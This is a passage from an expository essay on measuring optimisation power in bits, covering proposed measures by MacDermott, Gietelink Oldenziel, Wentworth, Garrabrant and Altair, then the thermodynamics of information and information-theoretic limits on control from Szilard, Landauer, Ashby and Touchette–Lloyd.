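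MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel rejected it for a different reason. Suppose the analyst adds a derailment to the list of outcomes, with a utility of −1,000,000 and a baseline probability of zero. The weekday trains are now 1,000,010, 1,000,009 and 1,000,000 units above the worst outcome, so each supplies almost exactly a third of the total. The 6:00 scores 1.58 bits and the 6:30 scores 0.58, and the Sunday scores are the same. Their paper *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes the effect as making the score arbitrarily low, because nearly all of the baseline's utility then comes from avoiding the disaster. The paper's formula instead pushes the scores up until they match those of the ranking measure. The objection still holds, because adding an event that cannot happen has removed the information about how much better one train is than another.

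### Utility as description length

John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) uses a different method to measure optimisation in bits. An efficient code gives short descriptions to likely states and long ones to unlikely states, as Morse code uses one dot for "e" and four symbols for "q". The ideal length for a state is its surprisal. Wentworth chooses the probabilities to suit the goal rather than to match how likely the states actually are. For a builder who wants a house, the code can assign a high probability to a finished house. Piles of timber then take many bits to describe, and building the house shortens the description of the site.

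Any utility function over a finite set of outcomes yields such a code. In base 2, its probabilities are

Q(x) = 2^u(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of 2^u(y) over all outcomes y.

The description of outcome x then takes log₂ Z − u(x) bits. Averaging over the results of an action a gives

average length = log₂ Z − (expected utility of a).

The left-hand side is a cross-entropy, the average number of bits needed to describe outcomes from one distribution using a code designed for another. Z is the same for every action, so the action with the highest expected utility is the one with the lowest cross-entropy.

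On a weekday, the three trains have probabilities proportional to 1,024, 512 and 1, which give description lengths of 0.59, 1.59 and 10.59 bits. On a Sunday, the lengths are 0.004, 9.004 and 10.004 bits. Catching the middle train instead of the last shortens the description by 9 bits on a weekday and 1 bit on a Sunday, so the measure gives different results for the two days.

But 9 and 1 are just the utilities. If the traveller counts quarter-hours, the weekday utilities become 20, 18 and 0, and the same train on the same evening saves 18 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues against reading the construction as a measure of optimisation power because an action's extra bits are its extra units of expected utility. Wentworth's derivation also leaves the choice of scale open, since 2^(αu) works as well as 2^u for any positive constant α.

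In the comments, Wentworth nevertheless argued that compression gives "large" and "small" changes a meaning that utility does not. A reader called localdeity had imagined a world of 2¹⁰⁰ states in which someone likes three-quarters of the states and dislikes the rest. Naming one of the liked states takes 99.58 bits instead of 100. Wentworth thought this tiny saving was correct, since such a person is easy to satisfy. But the figure of 99.58 holds only if the code gives the disliked states no probability, which is the limit of very large α. With utilities of 1 and 0 and α = 1, a liked state takes 99.81 bits, so the saving is less than half as large even though the preferences are the same.

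localdeity also tested the idea against physical work. A wall has ten rows of ten cubby-holes, and somebody must put ten heavy rocks into them. One person wants the rocks in the top row, another in the bottom row and another in the left-hand column. Each wants one arrangement out of about 1.7 × 10¹³, which is 44 bits, but the top row takes far more lifting. Wentworth replied that energy is a limited resource with other uses, so a full account would include the bits it could have saved elsewhere. localdeity answered that stored energy usually ends up as waste heat, which has *more* possible states than a charged battery. Wentworth's reply explains why people economise on energy. It doesn't provide a rule for converting the 44 bits into joules.

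A related problem arises when utility has no upper limit, as for someone who always wants one more paperclip. Z is then infinite, so Q is no longer a probability distribution. Wentworth drops Z and keeps only the differences in length between outcomes, which remain finite. An outcome with one more paperclip is α bits shorter than the one without it, although neither has a defined length by itself.

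### The likeness to Boltzmann's distribution

Wentworth's distribution has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution in physics. A body in contact with a heat bath at temperature T occupies a state of energy E with probability proportional to e^(−E/kT). Low energy corresponds to high utility, and 1/kT corresponds to α, apart from a factor of ln 2 for the change of base. Adding a constant to every energy leaves the probabilities unchanged, as does adding a constant to every utility.

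Energy is measured in joules and temperature with a thermometer, so kT at 300 kelvin has a definite value, 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A state with this much more energy is about 2.7 times less likely. No comparable instrument measures α. Ortega (2015) develops a related theory of decisions whose limiting cases include two familiar rules, expectimax, which averages over chance, and minimax, which prepares for the worst. Such a theory can describe how an agent chooses without providing a unit for what the agent achieves.

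Wentworth splits the cross-entropy into the entropy of the results and their KL divergence from Q. He interprets this to mean that an optimiser makes the world more predictable and more like the model Q. The claim about resembling Q can mislead. A traveller who caught weekday trains with exactly the probabilities in Q would have zero divergence and an average description length of 0.93 bits. Always catching the 6:00 needs only 0.59 bits, so a maximiser who can choose freely will not copy Q. The interpretation holds when something keeps the entropy fixed. Wentworth shows that one can always arrange this by adding extra variables to the description of the world, but the optimiser then matches the enlarged model rather than the original Q.

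Wentworth thought the neuroscientist Karl Friston had probably said all this already. MacDermott confirmed in a comment that this cross-entropy, with preferences written as probabilities, is part of "expected free energy", a quantity Friston uses to explain how agents choose. Friston adds a term for the information an agent expects to gain.

### Seven requirements

After these attempts, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel set out in August 2023 what a good measure should do. It takes a baseline distribution, the distribution that an action produces and a utility function, and returns a number. They wanted it to have these properties:

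1. Continuity. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly.
2. Invariance under positive scaling. Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged.
3. Invariance under translation. So does adding a constant to every utility.
4. Zero for unchanged expected utility. An action that does no better than the baseline on average scores 0.
5. Strict monotonicity. Of two actions, the one with the higher expected utility scores higher.
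6. Convex-linearity. Choosing between two actions by a coin toss scores the average of their scores, and likewise for other odds.
7. The measure is interesting and not weird. It should offer more than expected utility does, and impossible outcomes should not be able to wreck it.

The ranking measure and the measure based on the worst outcome both have properties 2, 3 and 6 and lack 1, 4 and 5. The ratio adapted from Altair's 2012 post has all of the first six properties except property 3.

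Their impossibility argument shows that the first six properties tightly constrain a measure. Suppose a measure has all six, and let f(x) be its score for getting outcome x with certainty. By convex-linearity, the score of any action is the average of f over its possible outcomes. So f behaves like a utility function, and the score like an expected utility.

By strict monotonicity, averaging f must put all actions in the same order as averaging u. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem says that two functions which order all gambles alike can differ only in scale and zero point, so f = c·u + d for some positive c. The baseline has to score 0, which fixes d. What remains is

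score = c × (expected utility of the action − expected utility of the baseline).

The factor c can depend on the baseline and the utilities but not on the action. The invariance properties require only that c halves when the utilities double and does not change when a constant is added to them. For example, one could divide by the difference in utility between the best and worst trains, which gives the weekday 6:30 a score of 0.27. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel find this kind of measure dull because it is just an expected utility in chosen units, and they conclude that property 7 fails.

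They call this moderately strong evidence, which seems right. "Interesting" has no formal definition, and they acknowledge that a subtler choice of c might be useful. AlexMennen's standard deviation is one candidate. If it is calculated over the baseline, the impossible derailment doesn't affect it, and two people with different preferences can compare how far each has beaten the baseline. But the resulting measure becomes infinite when the baseline makes one outcome certain, and it is in standard deviations, which have no direct connection with the number of blind tries.

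The first five properties also contradict each other unless we leave out the case where the traveller is indifferent between all trains. If all the utilities shrink towards zero in proportion, the score stays constant by property 2. In the limit, the traveller is indifferent between all trains, so the score is 0 by property 4. Continuity would then force every score to be 0, which contradicts property 5.

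One commenter questioned properties 4 and 5 themselves. Someone who wants money could take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, it scores higher under property 5, though the robbery may be much harder. The reply was that perhaps only useful optimisation deserves credit. This is the same dispute about difficulty and effect, which adding utilities cannot settle.

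### Garrabrant's least disturbance

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel also published a proposal from the AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant that gives up convex-linearity. It starts from a measure of disturbance that takes no account of goals, the KL divergence from the baseline p to some other distribution q. The optimisation in an action is the *least* disturbance that would have achieved an expected utility at least as high:

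score = the minimum of D(p‖q) over every q whose expected utility is at least that of the action.

An action that shakes up the world for little benefit gets little credit, because a gentler change would have done as well.

A traveller who makes sure of the weekday 6:30 has an expected utility of 9. The least disturbance that reaches 9 leaves the chance of the 6:30 at one-third, raises the chance of the 6:00 to 60% and cuts the chance of the 11:00 to 6.7%. Its divergence, 0.49 bits, is the score. Making sure of the Sunday 10:30 gives an expected utility of 1, which is worse than the baseline's 3.67. For losses, the proposal subtracts the least disturbance needed to get back to the baseline's expected utility, which gives −0.51 bits here.

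| Certain result | Ranking | Above the worst outcome | Standard deviations | Garrabrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday 6:30 | 0.58 bits | 0 bits | +0.59 | +0.49 bits |
| Sunday 10:30 | 0.58 bits | 0 bits | −0.59 | −0.51 bits |
| Weekday 6:00 | 1.58 bits | 0.93 bits | +0.82 | infinite |
| Sunday 6:00 | 1.58 bits | 0.14 bits | +1.41 | infinite |

A measure that is not convex-linear cannot score single outcomes. If two outcomes are equally likely under the baseline, raising the chance of the better one to 90% scores 0.74 bits. Tossing a coin to decide whether to do this or leave things alone makes the chance 70%, which scores 0.13 bits, about a third of 0.37, the average of the two options' scores. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel compare the lack of single-outcome scores to having a notion of entropy without a notion of information. An analyst who knows which train the traveller caught,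 but not the chances of each, cannot calculate a score.

They thought the proposal was interesting and not obviously weird. But the infinite scores in the table are a reason for caution. D(p‖q) is infinite whenever q gives zero probability to an outcome the baseline allows, so guaranteeing the best train gets an infinite score. The proposal is also vulnerable to adding an impossible outcome, this time a very good one. If we add a windfall with a utility of 1,000,000 and a baseline probability of zero, a distribution q that gives it fewer than three chances in a million already has an expected utility of 9, so the score for the weekday 6:30 falls from 0.49 bits to about four millionths of a bit.

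Both faults come from the order of the two distributions in the divergence, and the post allows other measures of disturbance. Minimising D(q‖p) instead gives the weekday 6:30 a score of 0.33 bits and the 6:00 a score of 1.58, and the windfall has no effect because q cannot give probability to outcomes that the baseline rules out. The minimising q is then proportional to p(x)·2^(βu(x)). This is Boltzmann's form again, but here nobody has to choose the constant β, because the expected utility that q must reach determines it, much as the average energy of a gas determines its temperature. Doubling the utilities halves β and leaves the scores unchanged.

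This version also gives a partial rule for combining scores across tasks. If two independent tasks have utilities that add, their bits add if and only if β is the same in both. When β differs, the joint score is lower than the sum, because a smaller change could reach the same total utility by shifting effort between the tasks. The score still depends on the baseline and does not bound any physical quantity.

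MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel stopped there and invited others to continue. They suggested looking at sequences of actions, where one might expect the optimisation in independent steps to add up, as Shannon's information does. They also mentioned, but had not explored, weakening convex-linearity to convexity, so that a mixture of actions would not have to score exactly the average of their scores.

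### Optimisers and agents

By 2023 Altair had abandoned utilities. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization* he says that the ranking in his framework is not a utility function. A system optimises if its state moves up an ordering, and the ordering does not have to specify how far apart the states are. He told MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel that they were studying a real concept, roughly what "utility function" already means, but that optimisation is a separate and more general concept.

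Altair argues that utilities belong to agents, which must choose between actions with uncertain results. Suppose five states run from A, the worst, to E, the best, and a system starts in C. One action gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and another gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. The ordering alone doesn't determine which action is better. If the five states are evenly spaced in utility, the two actions tie, so a slightly larger gap between D and E would favour the second. Altair argues that neither natural selection nor gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their parameters in whichever direction reduces the error, involves such choices. Dovetail likewise treats an agent as a special type of optimisation process.

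Other readers doubted that the distinction is so clear. One pointed out that an agent could act without ranking the two gambles, for instance by picking one at random. Another imagined a ball that rolls into a large hole twice as often as a medium one and ten times as often as a small one. The ball is plainly not an agent, but the reader thought these frequencies might serve as something like utilities for it. Altair answered that he was working with deterministic systems, in which a thing either happens or doesn't.

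*Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) criticises that restriction. Even in a deterministic world, an analyst with only an ordering must choose the moment at which to compare two systems, because ranks cannot be averaged over time. The problem is worse when outcomes depend on chance, because deciding which system optimises more then takes real numbers. For example, one system might reach the best state half the time and the third best half the time, while another reaches the second best 99% of the time and the fourth best otherwise.

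Altair's bits are real numbers, so the 2024 post considers using them to measure how much better one state is than another. With four equally likely states, the system that splits its results between best and third best averages 1.21 bits and the steadier one averages 0.99. If the baseline instead gives the best state a probability of 40%, the second best 10% and the others 25% each, the first system's average drops to 0.87 bits while the steadier one's stays at 0.99. The ordering of the states and the systems' behaviour are the same in both calculations, so the distances between states come from the baseline. Each system's score is then an expected reward, with surprisal as the reward.

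## What it costs physically to put a system in order

A score in bits does not determine how many joules an agent uses, but physicists know the minimum energy needed for one part of what an agent does, removing uncertainty about a physical system. They worked it out while defending the second law against a thought experiment. In *Theory of Heat* (1871), James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being, later known as Maxwell's demon, that guards a door between two halves of a gas. It lets fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other, so one half warms up and the other cools. An engine could then run on the temperature difference, turning heat from a single body into work with no other apparent change.

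### An engine with one molecule

In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard reduced the demon's task to a single molecule in a box, kept at temperature T by a heat bath. Sagawa and Ueda (2007), in *Second Law of Thermodynamics with Discrete Quantum Feedback Control*, describe how the engine works. With the demon's memory included, the cycle has four steps:

1. Measure. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box and finds out which half holds the molecule.
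2. Act. If the molecule is in the right half, the demon removes the empty left half and moves the right half into its place. The molecule is now on the left, wherever it started.
3. Extract work. The partition becomes a piston, and the molecule slowly pushes it until the box is back to its full size. The volume has doubled, so the work is kT ln 2, and the same amount of heat flows in from the bath.
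4. Reset. The box is as it was at the start, but the demon's memory still holds "left" or "right". The demon must blank it before the next cycle.

At 300 kelvin, the third step yields about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One cycle for every molecule in a mole would yield 1,729 joules, the same work that the gas in the cylinder did on its piston. The gas could do this only once before somebody had to compress it again, but the demon could apparently repeat its cycle forever, which would violate the second law if the fourth step required no work.

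### The price of a blank memory

Brillouin tried to save the second law by arguing that measurement produces the required entropy. The accepted answer, which Rolf Landauer began in 1961 and Charles Bennett completed in 1982, is that the entropy comes from resetting the memory.

Measurement can in principle be done without dissipating heat because it doesn't merge any states. The blank memory changes to "left" or "right" to match the molecule's position. There are two possible situations both before and after, so the step could run backwards. A reset leaves the memory blank whether it held "left" or "right". The underlying laws of physics never turn two different states into the same state, so the difference has to survive somewhere outside the memory. The surroundings then have twice as many possible states as before, and their entropy rises by k ln 2. If they are a heat bath at temperature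 T, they receive at least kT ln 2 of heat, which is Landauer's bound. The reset therefore takes at least as much work as the demon gained from the piston. The review *Stochastic thermodynamics, fluctuation theorems, and molecular machines* (2012) explains that including this work restores the ordinary second law.

In 2014 the physicists Yonggun Jun, Momčilo Gavrilov and John Bechhoefer tested the bound with a microscopic particle in water. A feedback system pushed the particle as if it were in a landscape with two valleys, which stood for 0 and 1. To erase the bit, they drove the particle into one chosen valley, wherever it had started. For very slow erasure the average work was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT, compared with the theoretical minimum of 0.69 kT. Similar manipulations that left both valleys possible could take almost no work. Some individual erasures took less work than the minimum, which the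 theory permits because the bound applies to the average.

*Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (Ebtekar and Hutter, 2023) corrects two common misreadings of the bound. First, losing information does not always produce heat. A memory that replaces a random bit with a fresh random bit loses the old value for good, but it need not release any heat because it is as disordered as before. Second, the bound does not give a computer's long-run energy use. The work used to blank a bit can be recovered by letting the bit become random in a controlled way that cools the bath, as the molecule does when it pushes the piston. Over many cycles, the work used and the work recovered cancel, and the computer's energy use depends on the entropy it produces irreversibly.

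### What a measurement is worth

Sagawa and Ueda asked how much work an agent can extract if its measurement is less informative than the demon's. For a system in contact with one bath at temperature T, their bound is

W ≤ −ΔF + kT·I,

where W is the work extracted, ΔF is the change in the system's free energy, and I is the mutual information between the system and the measurement result. I is in nats here, and one bit is 0.693 nats. Without a measurement, I is zero and the formula is the ordinary second law. In Szilard's engine ΔF is zero because the box returns to its starting condition, and I is ln 2, so the engine reaches the limit.

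If the demon misreads the molecule's side one time in ten, its measurement provides 0.53 bits of information, and the demon can extract at most 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ joules per cycle on average. To reach this maximum, it has to stop the piston when the side where it believes the molecule is takes up nine-tenths of the box. Nine times out of ten, the molecule pushes the piston and does work. When the reading is wrong, the demon has to do work to squeeze the molecule from half of the box into a tenth. If it moved the piston all the way to the wall, a single wrong reading would require it to do an unlimited amount of work.

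The bound also applies to engines that run between two baths. A one-molecule engine that takes 5.7 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat from a bath at 600 kelvin and releases waste heat to one at 300 kelvin can normally turn half of the heat it takes in into work, or all of it if it has one bit of information. But erasing the bit at 300 kelvin takes 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of work, which brings the net efficiency back to a half.

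The bound assumes that the system starts and finishes in equilibrium, though it can be far from equilibrium in between. *Universal validity of the second law of information thermodynamics* (2023) reports that the original analysis also assumes perfectly reversible feedback, and gives a more general treatment without this assumption. It also describes a later result by Sagawa and Ueda that measurement and erasure together require at least kT·I of energy under suitable assumptions. Brillouin was therefore wrong that measurement always requires energy, although a particular device may still use energy during measurement. *Quantum and Information Thermodynamics* (2016) describes measurement as creating mutual information and feedback as using it up.

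This is a real limit on conversion, of a kind that optimisation power lacks. *Information Thermodynamics* (2011) stresses that the inequality treats information on an equal footing with work and free energy. However, the inequality limits work in the ordinary sense and does not determine how much an observation can improve control over other things.

### Three places for the disorder to go

Most agents want to arrange something rather than run an engine. Daniel C starts from the usual picture of arranging, in which many possible starting points lead to a few end points. For example, timber that may lie anywhere on a building site ends up in the house, and a good chess player steers many different middle games towards checkmate.

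Reversible physics does not allow every part of the universe to be put in order at once. An eight-sided die shaken under a cup has eight possible states, and a reversible law must send them to eight different states. It can shuffle the faces, but it cannot turn all of them into an 8. Ebtekar and Hutter give a smaller example, an isolated switch, where the only deterministic operations are to leave it alone and to flip it. Setting the switch to on whatever its earlier position requires something outside it to end up different depending on that position, and there is nothing outside the universe as a whole.

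If the laws are reversible, it may seem odd that total entropy rises at all. The usual explanation divides the possible states of a system into small cells and tracks only which cell the system is in. States that start in one cell spread out over several, as if by chance. If the chances depend only on the present cell, then the gain in entropy over any period, ΔH bits, satisfies

average of 2^(−ΔH) = 1.

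A process that always lowered entropy would make this average greater than 1, so any falls must be balanced by gains. The equation also implies that entropy falls by b bits or more with a probability of at most 2^(−b). A fall of at least ten bits can therefore happen at most about once in a thousand tries, and a fall of a thousand bits practically never happens. Ebtekar and Hutter acknowledge that nobody has fully worked out which real systems can be divided into cells in this way.

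An agent can therefore put one part of the world in order only if total entropy doesn't fall. Daniel C lists three ways to do it.

An agent can put a system in order by releasing heat into its surroundings. A machine that turns any eight-sided die to 8, without recording what it showed before, must release at least Landauer's minimum heat for 3 bits. If the disorder has a pattern, the agent can lower this minimum by compressing the information first, but only before the heat mixes with the surroundings and destroys the pattern.

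The agent can also move the disorder into its memory. It looks at the die, records which face is up, and then turns the die to show the 8. This transfers 3 bits of entropy from the die to the memory. An agent with 30 blank bits can set ten dice this way before it has to clear its memory or stop. Daniel C therefore treats free memory as a measure of how much more ordering a demon can do.

Finally, the agent can use up mutual information it already has. If its memory contains an earlier record of the die, it can use that record to choose the turn, and nothing needs to become more disordered to compensate. The table shows the entropies in bits. The total entropy of the die and memory is the sum of their separate entropies minus the information they share.

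| | Die | Memory | Shared | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact record, before turning | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exact record, after turning | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| "High" or "low" only, before | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| "High" or "low" only, after | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Same report, wrong one time in ten, before | 3 | 1 | 0.53 | 3.47 |
| Same report, wrong one time in ten, after | 2.47 | 1 | 0 | 3.47 |

In the middle case, the agent knows only whether the die shows 1 to 4 or 5 to 8. If it shows 1 to 4, the agent turns it to the face four higher. The die then always shows 5 or more, but the agent has no information left to choose among those four faces. In each case the die's entropy falls by exactly as many bits as the die shared with the memory.

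The entropy of the memory does not fall. After the turn, its contents no longer carry information about the die, and erasing them will release the usual heat. Using the information seems to require no heat release only because the memory was filled earlier. If we include the measurement, this is the same process as absorbing disorder into memory, which Ebtekar and Hutter write as two reversible steps: (0, x) → (x, x) → (x, 0). The agent first copies the state x into its blank memory, then uses the copy to clear the original.

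The agent can also lose the shared information before using it. If somebody shakes the die again while the agent holds an exact record, the die and the memory still have 3 bits of entropy each but no longer share any information, so their joint entropy rises from 3 bits to 6. Ebtekar and Hutter count this loss as entropy production. Before the shake, the agent could have used its record to set the die, or the die to blank its record, without producing entropy.

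Daniel C goes further and says that the capacity to do work is the same as the capacity to optimise. The die is a counterexample. If it is already visibly showing a 1, turning it to 8 removes no uncertainty, so the minimum heat is zero. Yet for a player who wants a high number, turning it counts as 3 bits of optimisation power, measured against a fair roll. Some goals also require more disorder, as when a croupier shuffles a pack.

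### An entropy for a single state

All these entropies depend on a probability distribution, so Myrvold's angel could reduce them to zero just by revealing the system's exact state. Ebtekar and Hutter avoid this by using algorithmic entropy, which the computer scientist Péter Gács defined for an individual state:

S(x) = K(x) + log₂ π(x).

Here x is one of the small cells described above, and π(x) is its size. K(x), the description complexity of x, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a description of x on a fixed general-purpose computer. If all the particles of a gas sit in one corner, a short program can print their repeated coordinates, and the entropy is low. If they are scattered without any pattern, the program has to list each particle's coordinates separately.

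For an ordinary gas in equilibrium, this gives nearly the same number as the usual formula. Ebtekar and Hutter describe three situations in which the two differ, and they argue that the algorithmic version is right in each:

- Someone knows the exact state of a complicated system. Under that person's distribution the Shannon entropy is zero, as if anyone could now clear the system for free. But the knowledge has to be stored in a brain or some other memory, and the total description of system and memory is as long as before.
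- A robot flips a hidden coin to decide whether to drain its battery. The usual calculation predicts about half a charge of available work. The battery actually holds a full charge or nothing, and algorithmic entropy gives the right figure for each case.
- A state has a pattern that the chosen distribution misses. The usual calculation then underestimates how much work a suitable compression program could extract.

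Suppose a memory holds eight billion binary digits of pi. Someone who misses the pattern and takes the digits for coin tosses will calculate that blanking the memory must release at least 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ joules of heat. But a program of a few thousand bits can print the same digits. A reversible computer could in principle clear the memory with almost no heat by running the program to make a second copy, using that copy to clear the original, and then running the program backwards to clear the second copy.

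This is why Daniel C thinks algorithmic entropy makes an agent's capacity objective. A demon with a full memory can free space by compressing the data only if the data has patterns, whatever anyone believes about it. If an observer learns what is in the memory, the observer's brain changes physically and now shares information with the memory. That shared information can help clear the memory, so to the observer the demon's capacity seems to have grown. On this account, Myrvold's angel has provided a useful record without changing the system's entropy.

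The account requires a choice of computer instead of a choice of distribution, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. The shortest lengths on two computers differ by at most the length of a program that translates between them. Ebtekar and Hutter consider a deliberately pessimistic case in which the translator takes up 12 gibibytes, about 10¹¹ bits, which is less than 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin in physical units. A mole of gas gains 5.76 joules per kelvin when its volume doubles, so the choice of computer hardly matters for gases.

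The choice of computer does matter for objects that people arrange. A shuffled pack of cards carries 226 bits, and a ten-kilobyte translator between computers is more than 300 times as long. One could design a computer with an instruction that prints one shuffled order, and that order would count as simple on this machine. Ebtekar and Hutter reply that a realistic computer has a microscopic control head that is too small to contain arbitrary data, and that the laws of nature may determine which strings are simple. They leave a rigorous argument for future work. Algorithmic entropy is objective for large physical systems, but until someone supplies that argument, it has no single definite value for a pack of cards or a die.

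Nobody can compute K(x) in general, either. The length of any program that prints x is an upper limit on K(x), but there is no general way to rule out a shorter program. Gregory Chaitin proved that no method can establish a large lower limit on K for any particular string. If there were such a method, a short program could use it to find and print a string with a provably high K, but that program would itself be a short description of the string.

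Ebtekar and Hutter argue that this limitation is worth accepting, because a measure without it could not obey the second law. If one could prove large lower limits on a state's entropy, a short program could find a state with high entropy, and the same program could clear an existing copy of that state reversibly, as with the digits of pi. The entropy would drop from a high value to almost nothing, without a rise anywhere else. The argument is good and explains why no computable substitute will do, but it does not help an analyst who needs a number for a particular system. In practice, the analyst can choose a simple distribution and use a state's surprisal as an estimate, since most states drawn from the distribution have an algorithmic entropy close to their surprisal. The estimate then depends on a choice of distribution, which the definition avoids.

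### Learning that lifts a weight

If removing disorder takes energy, order can serve as fuel. Ebtekar and Hutter illustrate this with an imaginary organism that lives on compressible text. Its memory has room for 20 characters, of which 15 are blank. It clears a patch of its environment by moving 12 characters of junk into its blank memory, then copies its genome onto the cleared patch. With three blanks left, it swaps its waste for the string "YummyAlphabetSoup", compresses this from 17 characters to five, and has 15 blanks again. Every step is reversible, but the organism has used up the pattern in its food.

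An organism like this must be able to recognise patterns, so a better model of its environment should give it more energy. Boyd, Crutchfield and Gu (2020), in *Thermodynamic Machine Learning through Maximum Work Production*, derived an exact relation between the two. In their set-up, an environment produces a string of L symbols, each stored in a physical system. An agent meets the symbols one at a time. It leaves each one random and stores any work it gains by raising a weight, much as Szilard's engine gains work by letting a molecule whose side is known spread through the whole box. The agent's design contains a model of the environment, which assigns a probability to every possible string. On average, an efficient agent gains

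work = kT × ln(probability the model gives to the string) + kT × L × ln(number of possible symbols).

The second term is the same for every agent. The first is kT times the log-likelihood, which many machine learning methods maximise when they fit a model to data. The agent whose model best fits a string therefore gains the most work from it.

Taken one at a time, the symbols in the string 0101010101 look like coin tosses, and an agent without memory that treats them that way extracts no work. An agent that expects the symbols to alternate but doesn't know which comes first needs a memory. It extracts no work from the first symbol and kT ln 2 from each of the other nine. The table gives the work in units of kT ln 2 for this string and for a later one that starts with 1.

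| Model | Work from 0101010101 | Work from 1010101010 |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin tosses | 0 | 0 |
| Each symbol is 0 with 90% probability | −7.4 | −7.4 |
| Alternating, first symbol unknown | 9 | 9 |
| Exactly 0101010101 | 10 | unlimited loss |

An agent with a bad model loses energy, and the weight goes down. The last row shows overfitting, a familiar problem in machine learning. The model that gains the most work during training is one that predicts the first string and no other. When the next string starts with a 1, the agent is like the demon that pushes the piston all the way to the wall on a wrong reading. The follow-up paper *Thermodynamic Overfitting and Generalization* (2024) identifies this failure by the work an agent dissipates, which grows without limit. It adds an energy penalty for complex models during training, so that agents learn patterns that carry over to new data.

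The relation holds under strong assumptions. The agents are as efficient as physics allows, and waste nothing when the environment matches their model. Every symbol has the same energy before and after, so all the work comes from information. The agent's memory must track everything in the past that helps predict the future. Boyd and colleagues give each candidate agent a copy of the same fixed training data and select the one that gains the most work, but they leave its performance on later data to future research. The formula also leaves out the energy needed to build and compare the candidates. An ordinary computer that fits the same model to the same string uses electricity throughout and extracts no work from the string.

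Within these assumptions, the connection between learning and work is literal, because each extra nat of log-likelihood yields kT of extra work, or 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. The agent's only aim is to raise the weight, so its success is already measured in joules and this value is fixed. If the agent wanted the string to read 1111111111, the same model would still be useful, but the work formula would not measure how close the string came to that target. The agent that gains the most work leaves every symbol random, using up the order in the string, whereas the builder and the chess player are trying to create order.

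## How much steering an observation can buy

To build a straight wall, a builder checks each course of bricks with a spirit level and taps the bricks into line. Landauer's bound sets a minimum on the heat released if the builder later erases the readings, but it doesn't limit how much straighter one reading can make the wall. Several people have looked for such a limit. Some of their results can be proved, but the proofs concern different measures of change, and a limit on one measure need not hold for another.

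### Ashby's regulator

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published the first of these results in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a book on the study of control in machines and animals. Suppose a disturbance sets a dial to one of eight positions at random, and a regulator must then turn it to zero. A regulator that can make all eight turns can always succeed. If it can only leave the dial alone or give it a half turn, each final position can come from at most two starting positions, so at least four final positions remain possible.

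In general, the number of possible outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses, which is Ashby's law of requisite variety. In bits, the dial starts with 3, the two responses remove at most 1, and at least 2 remain. The law assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes when the response is the same. A spring that always pulls the dial back to zero breaks that assumption, and the dial then doesn't need a regulator.

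A regulator with all eight turns available still needs information about the dial's position to choose the right one. Ashby claimed more generally that a correct selection of n bits requires at least n bits of information. Picking the one right turn out of eight is a selection of 3 bits. If the regulator always picks correctly, its choice reveals where the dial was, so the choice and the dial's position share 3 bits of mutual information.

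A similar limit applies to a regulator that sometimes fails. Suppose its observation has m possible readings and it has a chosen action for each. Whenever it succeeds, it does so with one of those m actions, so its chance of success is at most the sum of the chances each action would have if used every time, regardless of the reading. The best single action must therefore succeed at least 1/m as often as the regulator does. Compared with always using that action, observing can multiply the chance of hitting a given target by at most m, so an observation with two possible readings can at most double it.

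This limits optimisation power only when the baseline is the best blind action. If a regulator with a b-bit reading hits its target every time, the best blind action hits it with probability at least 2^−b, so the regulator scores at most b bits. If the baseline is instead to leave the dial alone, a device can score without observing anything, as the spring does when it scores 3 bits for bringing the dial to zero.

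### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

Engineers call acting without observing the system's state open-loop control, and acting on an observation of it closed-loop control. A hand brake is open-loop and a thermostat is closed-loop. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), compared the two by how much they lower the Shannon entropy of the system. If X is the system's state before the controller acts, X′ is the state afterwards and C is the controller's own state, then

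H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C).

The left-hand side is the entropy the controller removes. ΔH(open) is the most any action could remove without an observation, and I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system and the controller. The controller can therefore remove at most one bit of entropy beyond the open-loop maximum for each bit it gathers.

The first proof used the conservation of entropy in a closed system. A later one, from Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), is easier to follow and has three steps:

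1. Reading the system reduces the controller's uncertainty about it from H(X) to H(X|C) on average. The difference is I(X; C).
2. Once the controller has a particular reading, it acts just as an open-loop controller would on a system with that smaller uncertainty. The action removes at most ΔH(open).
3. Someone who doesn't know the reading is at least as uncertain about the final state as someone who does.

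The theorem follows: the final entropy is at least H(X) − I(X; C) − ΔH(open). The second step works only if ΔH(open) is a maximum over every possible starting distribution, because a reading can leave the controller facing any of them. The 2004 paper states this requirement explicitly, but the shorter 2000 wording and the restatement in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) omit it.

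Touchette and Lloyd's example is a single bit, such as a switch that is equally likely to be on or off. The controller can only leave it alone or flip it. Neither action removes any entropy by itself, so ΔH(open) is zero. A controller that sees the switch and flips it only when it is off gathers 1 bit of information and removes 1 bit of entropy. If its sensor is wrong one time in ten, the reading carries only 0.53 bits of information. The switch then ends up on 90% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of entropy, so the controller has removed 0.53 bits, again the most the theorem allows.

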